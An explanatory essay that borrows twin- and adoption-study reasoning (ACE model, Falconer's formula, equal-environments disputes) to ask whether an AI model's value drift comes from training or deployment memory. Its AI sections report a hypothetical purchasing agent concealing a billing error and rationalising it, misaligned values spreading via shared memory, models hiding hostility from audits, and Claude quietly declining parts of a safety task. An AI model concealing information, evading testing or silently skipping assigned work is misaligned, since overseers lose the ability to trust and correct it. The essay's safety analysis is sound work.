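# Twin and adoption studies as models for explaining why an AI model's values change

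## The question of whether training or deployment changed a model's values

Twin and adoption studies are the main research designs of behavioral genetics. For about a century, researchers have used such designs to estimate how much of the variation in people's behavior is associated with their genes and how much with their surroundings. Developers of AI language models now face a similar problem. A model leaves training with certain tendencies, and after months of use it may give different answers about what is right. Developers then have to work out whether the difference came from training or deployment.

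In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company licenses a model to handle its purchasing. Before release, the developer tested the model on 200 questions and short tasks, running each many times. In one task, the model finds a billing error that an auditor missed, and it can mention the error or keep quiet. It mentioned the error in 97 of 100 runs. The company turns on long-term memory, a store of notes that the model writes and rereads in later sessions, and puts the model to work with suppliers. Six months later, an engineer repeats the test with the memory attached. The model now mentions the error in only 60 of 100 runs, and when the engineer asks why, it argues that an auditor who misses an error has no right to be told about it.

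Quite possibly nobody at the company noticed a change. According to *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a system's outputs can come to depend more on the history of an interaction and less on the current message while still looking helpful and coherent. The user may even find the system better attuned than before.

The engineer has two possible explanations for those 40 runs. The first is that use brought out a *trained disposition*, a tendency the model already has at release, whether or not it has yet shown. Training may have left the model with a tendency to conceal under certain conditions, such as after a long run of dealings in which candor cost its client money, and none of the 200 tests reproduced those conditions. The second is that the model had no such tendency at release and its *deployment history* created one. Deployment history covers everything an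 instance meets in use that can affect its later behavior: conversations, stored memories, its own notes, and later updates to the model itself. For example, a manager might have complained about candid messages, and the agent might have written itself a rule in response.

The remedy depends on the cause. If training caused the tendency, every other customer's copy of the model has it too, and the developer should retrain or withdraw the model. If the agent's history caused it, retraining may achieve little, since the next model could pick up the same habit from the same notes, and the company should control what enters the memory and what the agent is exposed to.

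If the engineer deletes the memory and concealment falls back to 3 runs in 100, that result does not show whether use created the habit or brought out a trained disposition. Deletion would have that effect either way, by erasing the habit or by removing the conditions that brought out the disposition. To make progress, the engineer would need to see what other models do with the same six months of notes.

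### How a released model can change

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input text into probabilities for the next word. Developers set the weights by first training a base model to predict text from a large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples and ratings, until it behaves as an assistant. Two instances that start from the same weights are *copies*. Developers can fine-tune the model again after release, and every instance that loads the new weights changes at once.

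Usually, a model's behavior changes while its weights stay the same, because its output also depends on the context, which is all the text in front of the model when it answers, including the conversation so far. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by asking models for a position, having them do something that filled the context, and asking again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had shifted its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. Models can also shift without a debate. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2 percent of political questions after reading long texts on the subject, although most models shifted less, and GPT-5 shifted on only 1.7 percent when it did its own research.

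A context ends with the session. Persistent memory carries part of it over, usually by saving text outside the model and fetching relevant pieces into later contexts, so the weights need not change. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), such memory is now standard in production agents, from coding assistants to personal ones. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's recall of past conversations in 2025, gwern, commenting on an essay by Seth Herd, inferred that the system was fetching text and summaries rather than fine-tuning a model for each user, because ChatGPT either recalled something from another session or did not, without the blurred recall one would expect from altered weights.

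Notes in an agent's memory can affect its work on unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, on tasks where those traits were irrelevant. All eight models chose worse settings for the outside software they used, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral. The 105 scenarios were repeatedly refined as a stress test, so these rates are much better evidence of how strongly memory can affect a model than of how often it does so in ordinary use.

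Reflection adds a further step, in which the model examines its own conduct, writes down a lesson and saves it for later. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also summarize, merge and delete their own notes. The paper points out that an error in an ordinary document store affects one lookup, whereas an error in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting can persist and compound, and that repeated summarizing can slowly distort a fact. Through this process, the manager's complaint in the purchasing case could become a general rule about auditors. The agent would then have written part of its own history, which makes it harder to treat that history as an outside cause.

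### Measuring a change in values

Here, a *value change* means a lasting difference in a model's measured value-related behavior before and after a deployment history, whether or not the model has values in the sense that a person does. An investigator needs to run the same questions and tasks many times on both occasions, because a model samples its answers and will sometimes change them even without a deployment history. For example, a model that conceals information in 30 percent of runs will do so about 6 times in 20, and counts of 4 one day and 8 the next could easily arise by chance.

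Tasks matter as much as questions when testing whether a model's values have changed. Geng and colleagues measured models' stated positions and also their actions, by having them choose between tools where each choice implied a stance. The two measures were only loosely related. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted on 24.9 percent of stated positions and 40.0 percent of actions. By contrast, GPT-5 shifted on 72.7 percent of stated positions and 43.3 percent of actions when its opponent used information to persuade it. Stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. An engineer who only asked the purchasing agent to describe its principles could therefore miss most of the change, or be alarmed by a change in its statements that didn't affect its actions.

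Whether a shift is "lasting" also matters. A shift that disappears when the conversation closes is weak evidence of value change, but the same shift counts as value change once the agent has saved it in memory and reads it back in every session.

### Why researchers expect deployment-time change

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that developers will give agents memory for economic reasons. An employee who could form no new memories would be hard to employ for most office work, however clever, and a model should not have to work out the same thing twice. Herd then argues that learning cannot be kept apart from values, because new beliefs govern how old values apply. Suppose an agent trained to be honest and harmless toward people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion. The agent would then behave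 differently even though the wording of its principle had not changed. An agent that reflected on its beliefs for long enough might also resolve the conflicts among them, a process Herd calls value crystallization. Herd does not claim to know where this would end up, since the final state might depend heavily on the path or might be predictable from the starting model.

Herd admits that the evidence in that essay is thin. It consists of anecdotes about chat instances that claimed to want to survive and groups of models that talked one another into radical statements. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. The argument that developers would build memory has held up, but the argument about values needs experiments, which Herd thought researchers could already run in simple text-based environments.

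Redwood Research's 2025 post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a tendency that training leaves behind but that rarely shows. Its example is a model that now and then dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. The model usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note into a shared memory, and later instances read the note and lean the same way. Redwood argues that values that include long-term influence have an advantage in this process because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

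Simple arithmetic supports this worry. If a behavior turns up once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, while a million runs in use will produce it about a hundred times. Redwood's argument goes beyond sample size, because even a developer who could build a fake memory as large as the real one could not reproduce the long chain of writing, reading and discarding that led to it. The model "started out" nearly clean, and it is hard to assign blame because training supplied the rare tendency and use made it common. The developer can still wipe the memory and return to the released state. Redwood itself called the risk speculative in 2025, with no clear concrete example and no settled idea of the medium through which values would spread.

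A year later, Redwood Research's 2026 post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* made the stronger claim that deployment is the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. A model that was hostile from the start would have to hide this through training and auditing, whereas one that turns hostile during an unusual task in deployment would have had nothing to hide at those stages. The post lists shared code, the internet, and tampering with memory files or system prompts as possible channels, and it cites the period when xAI's Grok kept calling itself "MechaHitler" on X. That episode does show a trait spreading through public text, but the trait was so conspicuous that the episode is weak evidence about whether a subtle one would go unnoticed. Redwood still rates the outcome as quite unlikely for current models,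 which are poor at planning and concealment.

For misalignment to spread, a healthy model must also continue what a bad one began. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* offers some early support for this, reporting that frontier models sometimes continue misaligned actions when testers place them partway through a sequence that has already gone wrong.

### What developers' risk reports cover

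Redwood's 2026 post also surveys what companies publish, and finds that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discusses misalignment that spreads during a particular deployment. The system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 have no substantive analysis of loss of control, although a separate DeepMind paper mentions "goal drift". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contains more relevant evidence, such as on monitoring, but doesn't discuss the spread of misalignment. Meta's report on Muse Spark reaches an overall judgment about loss of control, but doesn't discuss the spread of misalignment either.

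Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the main argument for being less worried about changes during deployment. Instances of Mythos Preview communicate mostly through text that automated monitors or employees see, so if corrupting information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, a person would probably come across it. Anthropic also concedes that no assessment before release can cover every situation a model will meet, and relies on data from real internal use to narrow the gap. Redwood largely accepts the analysis but objects that Anthropic's overall risk assessment doesn't use it and treats the model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of the whole deployment. Anthropic had already included a section with the same heading in its February 2026 risk report.

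Anthropic's August 2026 report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which testing should reveal, from context-dependent misalignment, which arises in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. thezvi also recounts that Claude quietly declined parts of a safety research task, which Anthropic's staff discovered three days later when someone read through the notebook by hand. Since such behavior can go unnoticed for three days in a research setting, an operator who wants to know when a purchasing agent changed needs results from the same test run at intervals.

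### Four terms from behavioral genetics

Parents usually give a child both genes and a home, so when a child of anxious parents grows up anxious, studying that family alone cannot show which of the two caused the anxiety. Behavioral geneticists therefore had to find people for whom the effects of genes and home can be separated, such as twins and adoptees, and work out what comparisons among them can establish.

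A *genotype* is the set of gene variants that an individual carries. If a gene comes in two versions, G and g, a person inherits one copy from each parent and so carries two G's, one, or none. A *phenotype* is an observable characteristic, such as height or a score on an anxiety questionnaire. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genotype, but if one is 170 centimeters tall and the other is 173, their phenotypes differ.

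*Variance* measures how far a set of scores spreads around its average. It is the average of the squared distances from that average. For the scores 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average is 6, the squared distances are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, and the variance is 8. Geneticists prefer variance to simpler measures of spread because variances add when influences are independent and their effects add. For example, if genes move a score up or down by 2, the home moves it up or down by 1, and all four combinations are equally common, scores fall 3 above the average, 1 above, 1 below or 3 below. Their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, which is the sum of the variance of 4 that genes alone would give and the variance of 1 that homes alone would give.

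*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of values go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose four pairs of siblings score (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3). The average is 2.5 on each side. Multiply the two siblings' distances from it within each pair, average the four products, and the result is 0.75; divide by the variance, which is 1.25 on both sides, and the correlation is 0.6. (Where the two sides differ in spread, the divisor is the product of their standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.)

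Adding ten points to the second sibling's score in each pair would leave the correlation at 0.6, because each score would stay the same distance from its own group's average. Similarly, if six months of use raised the concealment rate of every model in a group by 37 points, the correlation between their rates before and after would be 1, even though every model had changed.

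## How twin studies divide variation between genes and environment

Identical twins grow from one fertilized egg, while fraternal twins grow from two and are genetically like ordinary siblings. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and the home environments of both kinds are equally similar, the extra resemblance should come from genes. The classical twin design uses this extra resemblance to estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes.

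Most twin researchers use the *ACE model*, which splits the variance of a trait into three parts. A stands for additive genes, meaning gene effects that simply add up. C stands for the common or *shared environment*, the influences that make family members alike. E stands for the *nonshared environment*, the influences that make them differ, along with chance and measurement error. If the total variance is set to 1, A is the trait's *heritability*, the share of the variation in one population and range of environments that is associated with genetic differences.

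The formula comes from treating each person's score, measured as a distance from the average, as the sum of a part from genes (a), a part from the home (c) and a part from everything else (e). If the total variance is 1, the correlation between twins is the average, over all pairs, of one twin's score times the other's. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products. If the three parts vary independently, the six mixed products, such as one twin's genes times the other's home, average to zero. That leaves genes times genes, home times home, and everything else times everything else.

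Identical twins have the same a and the same c, so those products average to A and C. Their e pieces are unrelated and contribute nothing. Fraternal twins also have the same c, but their genetic products average to only half of A. Each parent passes on one of two copies at random, so fraternal twins receive the same copy from that parent only half the time. Using MZ (monozygotic, or one-egg) for identical twins and DZ (dizygotic, or two-egg) for fraternal twins, the two correlations are:

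rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A/2 = rMZ − rDZ, so A = 2(rMZ − rDZ). Substituting this into the first line gives C = 2rDZ − rMZ. E is whatever keeps identical twins from matching perfectly, so E = 1 − rMZ. These equations are known as Falconer's formula, after the geneticist Douglas Falconer.

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 on an anxiety questionnaire and fraternal twins at 0.35. Then A is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50, C is (2 × 0.35) − 0.60 = 0.10, and E is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. In this example, half the variation in anxiety scores is associated with genetic differences, a tenth with the homes people grew up in, and the rest with neither.

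*Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour* (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the doubled difference as a first estimate. Researchers usually then fit the same equations with software that also gives margins of error. Even then, the two correlations are just enough to solve for A, C and E, which leaves no information for checking the assumptions. The formula therefore gives an answer whether or not the assumptions hold.

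### What the formula takes for granted

The factor of one half for fraternal twins assumes that parents mated at random with respect to the trait. If tall people tend to marry tall people, their children are more likely to get similar variants from both parents, and fraternal twins end up more than half alike genetically. Suppose the true values in the anxiety example are A = 0.50 and C = 0.10, but fraternal twins' genetic effects correlate at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Then rDZ rises to 0.40, and the formula gives A = 0.40 and C = 0.20, wrongly attributing a tenth of the variance to the shared environment instead of genes.

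The formula also assumes that gene effects add up. Under dominance, one copy of a variant can have nearly the effect of two, and fraternal twins resemble each other in such effects only a quarter as much as identical twins do. For example, if a trait has additive effects of 0.30, dominance effects of 0.20 and a shared environment of 0.10, identical twins correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. The formula then gives A = 0.60 and C = 0, which misses the shared environment entirely. Researchers cannot estimate dominance and shared environment separately from twin pairs alone, as *Testing for SES differences in the responsiveness of educational expectations* explains, so they usually choose one. They include dominance if the fraternal correlation is less than half the identical one, and shared environment otherwise.

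The mixed products average zero only if genes and environments are unrelated. For example, parents with more genetic variants associated with education may buy more books, and their children then get both the variants and the books. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2021) note in *How to estimate heritability, a guide for genetic epidemiologists* that such effects are counted in C, provided both kinds of twins experience them similarly. Genes and environments can also interact, meaning that the effect of an environment depends on a person's genotype. According to *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, this interaction is counted in A if the environment is shared and in E if it is not.

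Finally, the result applies to everyone only if twins are like other people. Hagenbeek and colleagues review evidence that they mostly are, in personality, thinking skills, health habits and mental illness, although twins are born earlier and lighter.

### When identical twins have more similar environments

The most disputed premise is the *equal environments assumption*, which holds that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments in ways that affect the trait being studied. Identical twins are treated more alike in some respects. As children, they more often share a room and playmates and dress alike. Such differences violate the assumption only if they affect the trait.

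The equal-environments assumption fails when identical twins' shared environments are more alike than fraternal twins'. Let r be the correlation between fraternal twins' shared environments, with identical twins' still at 1. The formula then gives A + 2C(1 − r) for genes and C(2r − 1) for the home. Suppose genes and the home each truly account for 0.44 of the variance, and r is about 0.61. Identical twins correlate at 0.88 and fraternal twins at 0.22 + 0.27 = 0.49. The formula gives about 0.78 for genes and 0.10 for the home, so a trait that genes and upbringing influence equally looks mostly genetic. If r were 0.5, the formula would give zero for the home, because the home's effects would correlate at 1 in identical twins and 0.5 in fraternal twins, just as additive genetic effects do.

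The size of the error depends on the true value of C, since unequal homes cause little error when homes have little effect. Twin researchers often report a small C, but this is weak reassurance because the same inequality that inflates the estimate of A also lowers the estimate of C.

*A Test of the Equal Environment Assumption* (Derks, Dolan and Boomsma, 2006) reports a simulation with nearly the same result. The simulation generated data on three related traits, with a correlation of 0.70 between fraternal twins' shared environments, and then fitted a model that wrongly assumed the correlation was 1. For a trait whose true shares were 44 percent genes, 44 percent home and 11 percent E, the model estimated 78, 11 and 11 percent. With the same correlation, the plain formula would be less wrong, giving about 70 percent for genes and 18 percent for the home. The two need not match, because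 the simulation fitted all three traits jointly, including the correlations among them. Across the paper's examples, the estimate for genes was 5 to 34 percentage points too high. The estimate for E hardly changed, as expected, because it depends only on identical twins.

Dalmaijer and Armstrong (2020), in *Cultural evolution shaped human's uniquely sensitive disgust avoidance*, cite that simulation in a dispute about whether parents teach children disgust. Several twin studies had attributed about half the variation in disgust sensitivity to genes and half to the nonshared environment, which seemed to leave no role for parents. Dalmaijer and Armstrong reply that parents correct children who reach for something revolting and leave alone those who don't. They argue that a child's environment therefore depends partly on the child's genes, which violates the assumptions of the twin method.

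One way researchers have tested the assumption is to look only at identical twins, or only at fraternal twins, and check whether the pairs whom people treated more alike are also more alike in the trait. According to Derks and colleagues, Loehlin and Nichols did this in 1976 for ability, personality, interests and relationships, and found correlations between −0.15 and +0.22, about what chance would produce. Later studies of depression, anxiety disorders and several kinds of substance dependence also supported the assumption, though there were signs that it fails for bulimia and for starting to smoke.

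Another test uses twins who are wrong about whether they are identical or fraternal. How people treat them should depend on which type they are believed to be, while their genetic similarity depends on their actual type. Scarr and Carter-Saltzman found in 1979 that twins' resemblance on cognitive tests matched their actual type. On personality, fraternal twins who thought they were identical were more alike than other fraternal twins, but blood markers suggested that they were also more alike genetically, which may be why they were mistaken.

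Hagenbeek and colleagues conclude from this literature that the equal environment assumption holds for most traits. Barry and colleagues estimate that the likely bias from a violation is a modest 7 to 14 percent. Critics draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same studies. *The equal environment assumption of the classical twin method* examines the studies cited in support of the assumption and concludes that it doesn't hold up. In *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015) object that nobody had tested it for schizophrenia against the childhood experiences most likely to matter, such as bullying, abuse and neglect. Asking whether twins dressed alike is a poor substitute for measuring those experiences.

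Proof that identical twins meet more similar adversity than fraternal twins would not by itself refute the equal environments assumption. Eaves, Foley and Silberg (2003), in *Has the "Equal Environments" Assumption Been Tested in Twin Studies?*, point out that people partly choose their surroundings, and that twins with the same genes may choose similar ones, so the greater similarity of environment could result from genetic similarity. This is a good defence of the assumption, but it also makes the assumption hard to refute. Finding no difference in adversity would not prove the assumption either, because a study that measures one aspect of the environment can't rule out differences in the others.

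Derks and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a measure by estimating the correlation between fraternal twins' shared environments directly, using several related traits per twin and some further restrictions. They found no detectable violation of the equal-environments assumption for spatial ability or childhood aggression. However, they calculated, for other examples, that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.70 would take at least 508 twin pairs, and detecting 0.90 would take thousands. The spatial data covered 304 pairs, so a serious violation could have gone undetected. The aggression data, from 1,534 pairs, are much better evidence.

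### Fifty years of results

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The analysis covered 2,748 publications, 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, or about 2.2 million after correcting for studies that counted the same pairs for several traits. Across all traits, reported heritability averaged 0.49 and the reported contribution of shared environment averaged 0.17. No trait had an average heritability of zero.

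The pooled correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Falconer's formula turns those into a heritability (A) of 0.60 and a shared-environment component (C) of 0.04, which don't match the reported averages. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers choose between shared environment and dominance in their models. Researchers fit C when the correlations imply a positive value for it and fit dominance when they imply a negative one, so negative estimates of C never enter the average. This raises the average C and lowers the average heritability.

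In 69 percent of studies, the data were consistent with identical twins correlating exactly twice as strongly as fraternal twins. Additive genes with no shared environment would produce that pattern. Polderman and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation but say the pattern doesn't prove it. In the dominance example above, the correlations are 0.60 and 0.30, exactly two to one, even though shared environment affects the trait.

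A larger sample doesn't fix this problem. Nearly all the pooled studies rely on the same assumptions, so if identical twins' environments are more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that matter, 14 million pairs will give the same wrong answer as 14,000, with a smaller margin of error. In *The Heritability of Everything* (2015), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer was astonished that anyone had managed such an analysis but described himself as ambivalent about it. The sample was also geographically uneven, with Africa, South America and Asia together supplying under 6 percent of the studies.

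Some traits differ greatly from the average over all traits, and values are among them. Traits that Polderman and colleagues classed under "social values" had some of the lowest heritabilities of any group, and a shared-environment estimate of 0.27. The correlations for religion and spirituality, and for education, also suggested that the home has a substantial influence.

### Twin models that disagree

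In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that the classical twin design looks simple only because researchers have assumed the complications away. Adding other relatives, such as the twins' parents, spouses and children, gives researchers more correlations and lets them relax some assumptions, but they still have to choose which ones to keep.

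Gusev compares several such studies of educational attainment:

| Data | Assumption | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 982 families | Classical design | 34% |
| Same families | Spouses choose each other by education itself | 51% |
| Same families | Spouses come together through similar social surroundings | 36% |
| Norwegian registries | Classical design | 50% |
| Same registries | Partner choice estimated from twins' spouses | 44% |
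| Same registries | Twins' children added as well | 41% |
| Danish twin registry | Equal environments, with partner choice estimated | 41% |
| Same registry | Equal environments no longer assumed | 10% |

Some of the spread from 10 to 51 percent could reflect real differences among the three countries, so comparisons within a country are more informative. The two extended German models give estimates of 51 and 36 percent but fit the data equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. The German and Norwegian results also imply opposite errors in the classical estimate, since allowing for partner choice raised it in Germany but lowered it in Norway.

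The Danish result shows how much heritability estimates depend on the equal-environments assumption. When Bingley and colleagues instead assumed that twins share as much environment with their nieces and nephews as the twins' spouses do, estimated heritability fell from 41 to 10 percent, and the estimated contribution of the shared environment rose from 18 to 49 percent. The new assumption is open to doubt, since an aunt may well spend more time with her sister's children than her husband does. The team also fitted the model to half the sample and found that the estimates were similar in the other half. This shows that the result is stable within that population, but a model with a wrong assumption could pass the same check.

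The disagreement goes back at least to 1979, when Cloninger, Rice and Reich analyzed American data on IQ from twins, siblings, adoptees, parents and spouses. The twin comparison alone gave a heritability of 0.56. A model of all the relatives together gave 0.33, plus 0.27 for what parents pass on through upbringing, and the model fitted much better when it included an environment specific to identical twins. In several of these datasets, fraternal twins also resemble each other more than ordinary siblings do, although both share half their genes on average. Gusev argues that classical estimates at best describe only twins, without claiming that they must be wrong.

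### Estimates from DNA

Since about 2010, researchers have also been able to estimate heritability from DNA, without twins. They take many thousands of people who are not closely related and test whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA are also slightly more similar in the trait. Because strangers do not share a home, this removes much of the confounding between genes and family. Early versions measured only common variants and usually gave much lower figures than twin studies. Gusev cites estimates of 45 percent for height, compared with 70 to 80 percent from twins, and 6 percent for behavioral problems, compared with 58 percent from twins. This difference became known as the "missing heritability", and geneticists disputed whether rare variants explained it or the twin figures were too high.

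Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to answer that question in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. They used the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and about 40 million genetic variants, including many too rare for earlier methods. Across 34 traits, heritability averaged 0.284, ranging from 0.075 for number of children to 0.709 for height. On average, these estimates captured about 88 percent of the heritability the researchers calculated from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the UK Biobank.

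The 88 percent does not show agreement with twin studies, because the comparison was with estimates from relatives of many kinds, which are usually lower than those from twins. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, by Gusev, sets this result beside two others. One method, applied to 14 traits in Iceland, compares people while holding their parents' genotypes constant, so the remaining genetic differences come from which random half of each parent's DNA a person inherited. The other, applied to 14 traits among customers of the testing company 23andMe, tests whether siblings who by chance share more than half their DNA are more alike than those who share less. All three approaches gave average heritability near 30 percent, compared with about 41 percent from relatives and 50 to 60 percent from twins for the corresponding traits. Gusev concludes that twin studies inflate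 heritability about twofold.

Defenders of twin studies have several replies:

- Most of the heritability found in families did turn up in the DNA. For 25 of the 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues found no significant difference between the two estimates.
- The direct tests of equal environments described above mostly came out in its favor. A reader commenting on Gusev's essay asks what ordinary difference in treatment could be large enough to explain such a gap, and critics have yet to name one that would work for many traits.
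- DNA methods miss some genetic influence. Wainschtein and colleagues left out the very rarest variants and larger rearrangements of the genome, and Barry and colleagues say that estimates from measured variants can serve as a lower bound, though a cautious one.
- Gusev took the twin figures from other studies, with other participants and possibly other measures. A less accurate measure lowers heritability, so part of the gap could come from the questionnaires or tests.

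Gusev answers the point about missing variants by noting that the sibling method includes even the rarest ones and still gives about 30 percent, and that an exploratory analysis of 760 million ultra-rare variants added almost nothing. The point about different samples is stronger, and Gusev calls the twin comparison a rough approximation. A study that ran every method on the same people and traits would be much better evidence.

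DNA estimates also have problems, which are worst for the traits in dispute. Ancestry varies by place, and so do schools and incomes, so these estimates can count effects of place as genetic. Before any correction, the whole-genome estimates for education and for a reasoning test were between 48 and 61 percent. After corrections for ancestry and place of birth, they fell to between 32 and 34 percent, while the estimate for height barely changed. Gusev points out that nobody knows whether this correction is too weak or too strong. *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies* describes a similar problem in the newest kind of data. Among 306,991 people, the standard corrections captured recent ancestry poorly and left false associations between rare variants and traits that vary by place but aren't heritable.

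More recent work has mostly confirmed the figures for physical traits. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* gives heritabilities of 0.744 for height and 0.309 for body mass index. Rare variants account for about a tenth of the heritability of height and almost none of the heritability of body mass index. The paper's heritability analysis used the UK Biobank, as Wainschtein and colleagues did, so it is not an independent check on their results.

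According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, partisans on both sides think the whole-genome study has resolved the debate but disagree about how. DNA-based and twin estimates of heritability now nearly agree for height, but they still differ for schooling and behavior, where families plausibly pass on habits along with genes. Twin estimates for such traits are probably too high, though the evidence does not yet establish by how much.

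### What E contains

The dispute over A and C barely affects E, because E is 1 − rMZ and can be calculated without fraternal twins. E therefore appears to be the most secure of the three numbers, but it is the hardest to interpret because it is a remainder that includes everything that makes identical twins raised together differ.

Some of the nonshared environment (E) is individual experience, such as an illness, a friend or a teacher that only one twin had. Events that happen to the whole family can also count. If parents divorce and one twin becomes withdrawn while the other is relieved, the divorce has made them less alike, and its effect goes into E. The labels "shared" and "nonshared" refer to whether an influence makes siblings alike or different, not to how many of them experienced it.

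Chance in biological development also contributes to differences between identical twins. Hagenbeek and colleagues describe a study that sequenced the DNA of 381 pairs of identical twins in Iceland. The typical pair differed by 14 mutations that had arisen after fertilization, 39 pairs differed by more than 100, and 38 pairs did not differ at all. Identical twins can also differ in their conditions in the womb and in the chemical marks that turn genes on and off. In women, most cells silence one of their two X chromosomes, largely at random, so identical sisters can end up using different copies. These differences may help explain why one identical twin can develop schizophrenia while the other does not, even though the condition is highly heritable.

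E also includes measurement error, which can be a large part of it. In the anxiety questionnaire example, identical twins correlated at 0.60 and E was 0.40. If a fifth of the variation in scores is noise, from people misreading questions or filling in the form on a bad day, all of that noise goes into E, because the noise in one twin's score is unrelated to the noise in the other's. Half of E is then error, and only 0.20 of the original variance reflects real differences between the twins. Without the noise, A would rise from 0.50 to 0.625, C would rise from 0.10 to 0.125, and E would fall to 0.25. Statistical choices can also inflate E. According to *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study*, the usual fitting method can underestimate twin correlations when most people score near zero on a scale.

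E includes measurement error as well as experience, so calling it "experience" is a mistake, though the name "nonshared environment" invites it. A researcher who finds an E of 0.40 has not observed any experience, and twins who had led exactly the same life would still produce an E above zero. The researcher can estimate the error by giving each twin the same questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, and comparing that twin's two scores. To estimate how much of E is experience, the researcher has to measure particular experiences and check whether the twin who had them differs from the twin who did not.

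## How adoption studies separate origin from upbringing

In twin studies, children grow up with their biological parents, and researchers calculate the effect of the home from a formula. An adopted child gets genes from one pair of parents and an upbringing from another, so researchers can compare the child with each pair separately.

In the twin example, genes accounted for 0.50 of the variance in anxiety questionnaire scores and the shared environment for 0.10. A parent passes on half of their genes, so an adopted child's score should correlate with a birth parent's at half of 0.50, or 0.25, provided the same genes matter at both ages. Any resemblance to an adoptive parent should come only from upbringing. Scores should correlate at 0.10 for unrelated children raised in one adoptive home, who share only the home, and at 0.50 for identical twins raised apart, who share only their genes.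 None of these comparisons depends on the equal environments assumption.

Horn (1983) describes this as the ideal and lists what complicates it in practice. Some children stay with their birth parents for a while, agencies choose homes that resemble the ones the children came from, and neither the parents who give up children nor those who adopt them are typical.

### How real adoptions depart from the ideal

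Selective placement distorts both comparisons. If an agency places the children of educated mothers with educated couples, a child will resemble the adoptive parents partly because of genes and the birth mother partly because of the home. If the effects of separated identical twins' two homes correlate at *s* instead of zero, the twins correlate at A + *s*C, so the error is at most C. In the anxiety example, an *s* of 0.5 would raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.55, or to 0.65 if C were 0.30.

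Random placement removes the problem of agencies matching children to families. In *Nature vs Nurture*, the economist David Friedman describes an agency that assigned Korean American children to adoptive families at random between 1970 and 1980. Any link between a family's income or education and the children's later lives must then come from the home.

Random assignment doesn't widen the range of homes, though, since an agency still decides who may adopt. Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatrist who worked on a large Swedish adoption study, told VCU News (2015) that far more people in Sweden want to adopt than there are children available, so agencies try to pick relatively ideal homes. Data from these homes can show how much the differences among good homes matter, but not how growing up in a neglectful home would affect a child.

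Influences before adoption are harder to separate from genes. A birth mother carries the child as well as passing on half its genes, so if she drank heavily during pregnancy, the harm to her child would look inherited. Researchers with data on birth fathers can partly check for this, because fathers pass on genes but don't carry the child. Most children also spend some time with their birth parents or in an institution before adoption. In the Swedish study, the median age at adoption was six months.

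The Swedish researchers avoided some of these problems by comparing brothers. According to NEJM Clinician, they found 436 pairs of full brothers and 2,341 pairs of half-brothers in which the biological parents raised one boy and adoptive parents raised the other. When the army tested them at 18 to 20, the adopted brothers' IQs averaged 4.4 points higher among full brothers and 3.2 points higher among half-brothers. Each step up a five-point scale of the rearing parents' education was associated with another 1.71 points. Brothers differ genetically only by chance, so genes are unlikely to explain the gap unless parents chose which boy to give up for reasons related to his abilities.

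This gain is compatible with the other main finding of adoption research, that adoptees hardly resemble their adoptive parents in IQ once they grow up. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, calls those correlations extremely low. If every adoptive home raised every child's IQ by four points, the correlation between adoptees and their adoptive parents would stay at zero, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average. Averages are therefore the better guide to what adoption does for a child, while correlations are more useful for studying why adoptees differ from one another.

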